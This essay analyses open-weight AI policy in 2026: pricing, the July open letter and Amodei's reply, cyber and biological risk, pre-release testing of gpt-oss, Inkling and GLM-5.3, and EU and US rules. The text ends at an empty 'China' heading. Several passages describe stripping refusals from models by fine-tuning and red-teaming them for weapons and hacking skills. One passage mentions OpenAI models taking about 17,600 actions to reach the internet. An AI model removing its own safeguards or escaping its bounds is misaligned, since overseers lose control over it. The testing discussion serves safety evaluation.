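In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the head of an AI insurance company makes a good case that open models can limit the price of closed ones just by giving buyers a credible "right to exit". Suppose an open model costs a company $10,000 a month to run, the closed one is worth another $4,000 a month to it, and switching would cost the equivalent of $1,000 a month. A closed provider that charges more than $15,000 a month will lose the customer. The customer benefits even if it never switches, and it doesn't need its own hardware if independent hosts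 offer the open model.

This reply is weaker when the concern is power over future models. If Moonshot or Z.ai changed its training or stopped publishing, most users could not continue the work. These companies can also keep some control through licences. Tunguz reports that Z.ai requires hosts with revenue of $10 billion to go through a review before using its largest GLM-5.3 model. Open weights therefore weaken a provider's hold over existing customers more than they spread the ability to shape future models. That may be enough for someone who mainly fears that a provider or a government will cut off a tool they rely on.

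### The July letter and Amodei's answer

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including EleutherAI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, according to Microsoft's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

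The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They say open models also increase competition, keep customers from depending on one provider, and give defenders abilities comparable to attackers'. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of their models and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice their failures. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

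They ask the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal measures against its unlawful use. On defence, they discuss only cybersecurity and don't mention biological weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever advocating a ban on open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, whether or not it publishes them. His second is misuse, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because people planning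 attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access and give customers more control. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He thought tests before release should answer these questions.

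The two sides therefore disagree less about policy than the public quarrel suggested, and they differ more clearly in their commercial interests. Neither wanted a ban, and both supported some testing, though only Amodei wanted to make it compulsory.

| Party | What it sells | How open weights affect its business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Wider use of open models increases demand |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, including access to Claude | Customers may rent its computers for either kind of model |
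| Hugging Face | Services for sharing and running open models | It depends on a steady supply of them |
| OpenAI and Google | Mainly access to closed models | Cheap open models take customers from them |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | The same, and a ban would protect it |
| Moonshot | Hosted access and subscriptions | Free weights can attract paying customers |

Shepard (2026) notes the benefit to Nvidia. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that had never been his goal. Sacks, however, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

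A company's interests don't fully predict whether it signed. When the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent and would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. They may have changed their minds about the merits or the politics, and the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything.

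### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Fast patching matters more now that models can turn a published fix into an attack. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the company's public models could also build some with their safeguards off.

If a hospital takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If a model lets attackers build it in one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, and would have to install the fix by day 11 to get back to 10 days of exposure. A model can find the flaw and write the repair, but hospital staff still have to check that the update won't disrupt their equipment. Organisations like this also have more fixes to install when defenders find more flaws.

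Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software, and reports that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. Weeks earlier, Lambert had written that GLM-5.3's release had changed little and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. By 30 October he still largely believed that claim but was nervous about it, and said that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. His newsletter had signed the July letter.

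Black October doesn't prove either side's case. A rise in disclosed flaws may mean that defenders are finding them first, and Lambert doesn't establish how much of the rise came from open models. He also describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. A hosted model with looser safeguards might also have built it.

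Computing power affects the balance too, because an agent can keep trying after it fails. OpenAI's models took about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face incident, most of which led nowhere. If each attempt has a small, independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 17,600 independent attempts is about 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent learns from its failures, but the calculation shows why persistence can make up for a low success rate. OpenAI said its models had used a substantial amount of computation just to reach the internet.

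Defenders benefit because large software companies can afford more computation than most criminals, and one repair to a shared program can protect millions of users. But an attacker can concentrate on one weak target, while a defender has to protect everything it runs. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may also have no budget for processors. Publishing weights gives the attacker and the volunteer the model but not the computers to run it, so help with computing costs might do more for the volunteer than another release would.

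In biology, the balance may favour attackers more. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. A model might speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacture and distribution would still take time. Attackers also face practical work, and the only randomised trial found no clear benefit to novices. A capable attacker could plausibly have this advantage, but nobody has shown that current open-weight models can turn someone into one.

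### Scott Alexander's reasons to wait

Scott Alexander, a blogger who belongs to the AI safety movement and calls himself neutral about open weights, suggested in August that opponents should wait before campaigning for a ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that open models could make the difference between people being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights can last, because he expects somebody to eventually do enough damage with them to provoke a ban. But he thinks the first serious harm will be limited and that governments will react strongly to it. Campaigning beforehand would use up political influence that he would rather spend on the risk of a superintelligent AI taking control, which might happen without warning.

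He expects the first warning to come from hacking. Even in biology, he argues, AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack would be enough to cause a panic. He also notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed by Wikipedia is zero. This is only weakly reassuring, because the fear is of a rare attack that kills very many people, and such attacks barely affect the median.

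He recognises that biological attacks are so rare that none might happen between the time models pose a small danger and the time they pose a large one. Another weakness of his plan is that a ban after the first disaster could stop later releases but would not remove the model that caused it, or any stronger one already published. Waiting is therefore safe only if the warning comes before someone releases a model capable of much greater harm. Cyberattacks might well give timely warning of the danger from hacking, but governments would learn little from them about how close models were to helping with a biological attack.

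Alexander also identifies a gap in Amodei's position. Amodei praises open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If testing confirmed that and the rules then blocked publication, mandatory testing would in effect ban open weights for the most capable models.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers can test several of the disputed claims. They could compare the number of successful attacks before and after major releases, record how quickly organisations install fixes, repeat the biology trial with stronger models, and check whether closed providers cut prices when a good open model appears. None of these studies would be easy, particularly because private use leaves no log.

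Konwinski objects to a few companies controlling research, and Alexander prefers owning a model to renting one. Both positions are mainly about who should hold power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise treats restrictions as a threat to liberty as well as to innovation. Two people could accept every measurement of misuse and still disagree about whether the freedom to run these models outweighs the risk to strangers.

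The dispute over testing involves both kinds of question. The July signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. If protections come only after harm, victims suffer the consequences of a mistake. Testing first burdens developers, delays users and gives considerable power to whoever sets the threshold.

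## What testing should come before the weights are published?

A company can correct problems its tests missed in a model it hosts, but not in copies of weights it has published. Before publishing, it therefore has to test the versions that other people will make. OpenAI made the best-documented attempt at this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, by training the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it. Thinking Machines ran a narrower version of the same test on Inkling in 2026. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected partners tried the model. Most developers seem to do less than this, and even the best tests can't show that a model is safe to publish.

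### Why the shipped version is the wrong one to test

Developers have often estimated the harm an open-weight model could do from how often it refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. For example, gpt-oss scored about zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model practice in biology, it scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated human experts would score.

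Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they report that the gap in dangerous ability between the versions with and without safeguards was wider in larger models. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap it measures on a small model will be the same on a large one.

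Let S(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ on a test of some dangerous ability, and let m be a change that someone makes to the weights. Then

S(θ) ≤ max S(m(θ)) over the changes testers tried ≤ max S(m(θ)) over the changes attackers can afford

The first inequality holds if the unmodified model is among the versions tested, and the second if attackers can do everything the testers did. Testing only the shipped version gives the left-hand term. Worst-case testing gives the middle term, which is closer to the right-hand term that matters but may still be lower. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

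The right-hand term also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial in advance. Otherwise, when a report says a model gave no dangerous help, readers can't tell whether the assumed attacker was an amateur with a few hours or a state laboratory.

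### One family in 37

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation methods, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open-weight ones. They propose alternatives and systematically review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the practices they checked for, and most met none.

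The count describes practices and doesn't show that 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak to need much testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but users can't tell which ones did.

Tse and colleagues agree that open-weight models need their own kind of evaluation, and they list specific tests. They want developers to fine-tune, edit, compress, merge and distill their own model as an attacker might, then measure what the altered versions can do. They also want auditors to have access to the weights and the model's internal activity, since auditors can't try these changes through a chat window. Developers should also measure the marginal risk, and repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, methods, architecture, tools or form of release change. By that standard, Mistral would have had to repeat tests on Large 4, which it kept training after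 the hosted preview.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss but could train it much further. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

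For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. They also had o3, one of the company's closed models, insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

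| Test | gpt-oss after the extra training |
|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | Above the estimate for human experts |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Problems from unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the three open models tested |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level with o3, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
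| Professional hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

The hacking training achieved little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Web search hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They considered this feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably too conspicuous against a live system.

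Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" ability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level. Since the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 and not far above other open models, Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a little to the biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what was possible. They say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

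The conclusion is reasonable, but the test built from unpublished protocols supports it least. Biologists with doctorates wrote the questions from procedures they had used themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. On this test, gpt-oss was significantly better than all the other open models, even before the extra training. Web search may account for part of the lead, though it should help less when the protocols aren't online.

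The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same hostile training. It probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and so overestimated what gpt-oss added. But gpt-oss being close to the other models doesn't show that its capability is low. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Zhang points out that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

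Wallace and colleagues list further limits. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try teaching the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The result can also go out of date, because an attacker today can combine the same weights that OpenAI tested in 2025 with better agent programs and training data from stronger models.

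OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision to publish. Outsiders, including METR and SecureBio, gave feedback on the work. The paper does describe the attacker, the training and the scores in enough detail for a reader to disagree with OpenAI's conclusions.

### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for knowledge of weapons and hacking, for direct misuse, and with harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. They paired these prompts with harmless look-alikes to see whether the models could tell them apart.

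Four organisations then got early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them again. It found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models give.

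Using specialists for each subject is an advantage over OpenAI's approach. The fine-tuning study looks weaker, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not to become better at biology or hacking, while OpenAI trained for those skills too. Its post also doesn't state a budget for the imagined attacker or give any scores. The testers' conclusion also sets a low standard, because it covers both cases where they found no meaningful increase in real-world risk and cases where they found safeguards no weaker than those of other open models, which people can easily remove.

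Z.ai relied more on delaying the release. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would share the model with selected launch partners and publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that the company would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, say that vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and that Z.ai then widened hosted access and published the weights once the evaluations were complete.

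| | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with refusals removed | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Trained further in dangerous skills | Yes, in biology and hacking | Not reported | Not reported |
| Outside testers before release | SecureBio | Four organisations | Vetted security partners |
| Standard for release | Below "High", and little beyond other open models | No material risk beyond existing open models | Assessments complete, with no threshold reported |

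Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later wrote its risk framework together with Z.ai, so he isn't neutral, but the precedent matters because Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open models.

### What could two weeks establish?

Two weeks is enough for a well-equipped company to run automated tests, remove the model's refusals and run the tests again. Partners could also report jailbreaks in that time. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. This gave GLM-5.3 a head start, because only the later training was new.

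Two weeks isn't enough to learn how people will use a model. A 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quotes an estimate that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Outside tests of GLM-5.3 also took longer than two weeks. The US government's CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the model was announced, and Anthropic published its own after 46 days. On day 76 after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai could have given these testers the weights early under contract, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's research partners.

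Two weeks is also too short to help defenders much. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Z.ai presumably sent some of its reports before the announcement, but volunteers who maintain a project could hardly write, check and distribute many fixes in two weeks.

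Much of the protection Z.ai strengthened during the delay also stopped mattering when the weights came out. It had added a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The two systems work only on a hosted service, as does restricting sensitive functions to verified users. Anthropic removed the trained refusals from its own copy of the model.

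Z.ai's new licence term subjects hosting companies with revenue of $10 billion to a review. Z.ai could use that review to insist on filters, and also to protect its own hosting business. The term doesn't apply to smaller hosts or to anyone who runs the model privately.

### When "no worse than existing models" is the test

Thinking Machines' standard for Inkling is sensible, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one. The company also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A comparison of scores could miss these effects.

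But a model can pass this test because of something a competitor did. Suppose a developer finds in July that its model is much better at hacking than any open one, and holds it back. In August a rival publishes an equally capable model. The first developer's model now passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it or made it safer. If the rival tested carelessly, other developers' models are now being compared with a poorly tested one. RAND's count suggests this is common, since most of the model families available for comparison met none of its four practices.

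Wallace and colleagues also warned that small additions could accumulate until open models reached High or beyond. They recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer would ask whether its model adds to what people can already get, and whether it crosses a fixed line, such as giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Releasing a model that crosses the line would need a stronger justification than the fact that another model already has.

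A fixed risk threshold also has a drawback. If a rival's model above the threshold is already freely available, withholding a second one may only help the less careful company win the market. That is a fair argument for publishing, but the developer should then say openly that its model is dangerous and that it is publishing because withholding would no longer help, rather than use the much more reassuring phrase "no material additional risk".

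### What should open the next stage?

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open models in tiers, according to how much safety they have demonstrated. Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to define three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights if the risk stays acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers hosted access while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

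Thinking Machines describes the steps in more detail. A developer might begin by giving a few defenders hosted access so that they can find and repair weaknesses. It could then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, give safety researchers access to the internals, and open a monitored service to the public. It would release the weights last, if at all. This order makes sense because each step can reveal something the earlier ones couldn't. For example, public use shows what people attempt, while access to the internals shows how easily the safeguards can be removed.

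The company admits that it hasn't decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage of a release, how to treat uncertainty, or what should make a developer pause. It plans to publish stop conditions. Without them, a staged release can be hard to tell from an ordinary launch with a preview.

A lack of bad results is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard. Suppose they make 100 independent attempts to get a working attack out of a model, and all fail. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still produce that result about one time in twenty, because

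(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attacker who then made another 100 attempts at the same success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than they expect an attacker to make, or show that the model fails at some step that repetition won't solve. They should also decide beforehand how many successes would stop the release, since a developer that has already scheduled its launch will be tempted to explain away an awkward result.

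At present the developer decides whether to publish the weights, and it usually also chooses its outside testers, who may hope to be chosen again. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent auditing and a formal decision on whether to proceed at each major stage. If auditors can only advise, the company still makes that decision. Testers could have more influence, with little burden on the developer, if their contracts let them publish their findings before the weights came out. Government testers could do this, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that the US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

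A competitor's release weakens the case for waiting, because defenders already face a model of that strength. The tests are still necessary, because the second model may be better at some other task, easier to run on cheap hardware, or easier to fine-tune. A developer that is overtaken can reasonably shorten the waiting period meant for defenders and still finish its worst-case tests. Voluntary stages are fragile mainly because a developer that tests while its rival doesn't would lose customers. Someone other than the developers would therefore have to set the stricter conditions that Petropoulos and colleagues want for more advanced systems.

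### What could a small collective afford?

A collective could not repeat OpenAI's study because it does not have a million dollars to spare for computing, and the expertise is almost as hard to get. OpenAI recruited 12 biologists with doctorates just to measure how well people do on its unpublished protocols.

Cheaper tests would still reveal a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues have released a free toolkit that a collective can use to strip the safeguards from its own model and measure the result. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack on EleutherAI's filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $200. If the cost per step grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of steps stayed the same, the attack would cost about $2,000 on a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure could be well off in either direction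 because, according to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with model size.

The testing effort should also depend on the model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge whether a required test is worth its burden. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* explains that the burden includes computing, development work and disruption to the release, and that a test must first be suitable, meaning it would provide meaningful information. An expensive biology trial would probably not provide meaningful information about the RWKV-7 models of March 2025, which had at most 2.9 billion parameters. It might well do so for a collective's future model with abilities close to the frontier.

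When strangers can join a training run, they already have the weights by the time it ends, so testing only then is too late to keep the model private. The organiser would have to test at intervals during training and agree beforehand on what would end the run.

Shared tests could give collectives some of what they lack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixed versions of each model, attack procedures that others can repeat, and community review. These suit open weights particularly well because two laboratories can be sure they are testing the same file. However, later models may learn the answers to published questions in training. An outside evaluator could keep the most sensitive questions private and use them to test several collectives' models, which would spread the cost of writing them.

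Hosting sites are in the best position to notice an untested model, but they can't test every model. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models for generating text in July 2025. At $200 each, running even the cheapest attack on all of them would cost $40 million. Testing only the 100 most downloaded would cost $20,000 at the same price, though larger models would cost considerably more. A site could also ask every uploader to state which model theirs derives from, what they changed and whether they tested it afterwards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), an analysis of 500 cards on Hugging Face, finds gaps in this kind of information. Uploaders could answer falsely, but users could at least treat a blank field as a warning.

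### Which practices are common now?

In January 2025, Barrett and colleagues listed adversarial testing and risk controls, such as audits and staged release, among their baseline expectations for developers. More than a year later, developers have adopted these practices unevenly.

| Practice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model card | Common, often without important safety information |
| Refusal rates for the shipped model | Common among large developers |
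| Outside testing before release | Some companies, usually with testers they choose |
| Hosted access before the weights | Used for GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 |
| Testing with refusals removed | Published for gpt-oss and Inkling, still unusual |
| Further training in dangerous skills | Published for gpt-oss, otherwise rare |
| Repeating tests after material changes | Recommended |
| Stop conditions announced in advance | Recommended, and planned by Thinking Machines |
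| Outsiders with power to block a release | Proposed |

Of these tests, developers have the least excuse for skipping the one with refusals removed. It doesn't require biologists, an outside partner or months of delay. Strangers will make an uncensored copy of any popular model soon after its release, and a developer that skipped the test will learn what that copy can do at the same time as everyone else.

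## What do governments require of an open-weight release?

Of the European Union, the United States and China, only the EU has rules in force that make the developer of a powerful open-weight model assess and reduce its severe risks. US federal law requires nothing similar before publication, and California's law mostly requires documents from the largest companies. Since October 2026, China has required exporters to register certain AI technologies, and it proposes to license exports of its strongest models. These rules can bind the people who develop, supply or host a model, but they can't retrieve copies others have already downloaded.

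### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the rough threshold for text models at 10²³ training operations, so many small volunteer models fall outside these rules. Article 53 mainly requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

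A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, since outsiders can learn little about the training data from the weights.

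To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a developer that demands a separate licence for certain commercial uses doesn't qualify. Mistral Large 4 therefore seems to fall outside the exemption, because companies need such a licence to offer it as a service. Z.ai's review of large hosting companies may disqualify GLM-5.3 too.

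The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires it to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. (Protection against theft still matters for a model the developer plans to give away, because a thief could publish it before the tests are finished.)

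A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards.

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with duties limited to the modification. The guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Very few derivatives come close to that threshold. For example, the longest attack on EleutherAI's filtered models used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. People who publish uncensored copies will therefore almost never count as providers, and the original developer has to anticipate such copies in its risk assessment.

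These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer ordered to recall published weights can do little more than remove its own download page and ask others to do the same.

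### The United States

In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government not restrict open-weight models, but collect evidence about their risks and act if those risks grew. The agency saw benefits for research and competition, and did not find enough evidence of added risk to justify limits on the models then available. President Biden had called for the report in an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

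The current federal system is a voluntary review. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces it to an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a way for developers and the government to work together before a frontier model is released. Little about the review is public, but it appears to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

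That campaign responded to proposals against Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a 20 July Axios report, says that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have kept American companies from using their technology without a government licence. Officials were also considering limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

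Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought additions to the Entity List seemed certain. None had been made by 15 October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), which describes a milder mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. On 18 November, NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* carried a Reuters report that officials were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and the government had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. By early December, the July proposals seem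 to have produced no general ban and no sanctions.

Two states have gone further than the federal government, though neither forbids publishing weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers open-weight releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Only these larger developers can be fined under the law, by up to $1 million per violation.

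New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version leaves out that rule, which would have affected open-weight developers most.

A stronger American law might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), who want to constrain dangerous AI, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But they think restricting an open release would be a prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights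 are speech but recommends that any licensing system include the protections for speech.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or information abroad, or to share the information with a foreigner at home. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam argues that these controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". American rules from the last two years give some idea of where those might be.

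American export regulations generally don't cover published weights, because anyone can obtain them freely. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, created a control on model weights but applied it only to closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also left out any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have freed more closed American models from control. The exclusion left most open development outside the system, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects, but a licence requirement would have done little about files that people could already download.

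The government never enforced that rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and tightened the controls on chips instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with remote computing above a set limit. As the new controls measure it, the limit is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The licence requirement can slow the training of the next model.

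Governments can also control hosted access, as Anthropic's three-week suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. Mondaq calls it novel for the Commerce Department to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that using a hosted model counts as receiving its technology, since the department's export-control bureau has traditionally taken that to mean being given something like source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody has settled what counts as an export when the model stays in the country and its abilities are available everywhere.

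American controls most affected models whose developers could already cut off a customer. For an open-weight model, they work best before publication, when they can cover the chips needed for training and the still-private weights. After publication, the government can act only against companies that host or use the model, mostly under other laws.

### China

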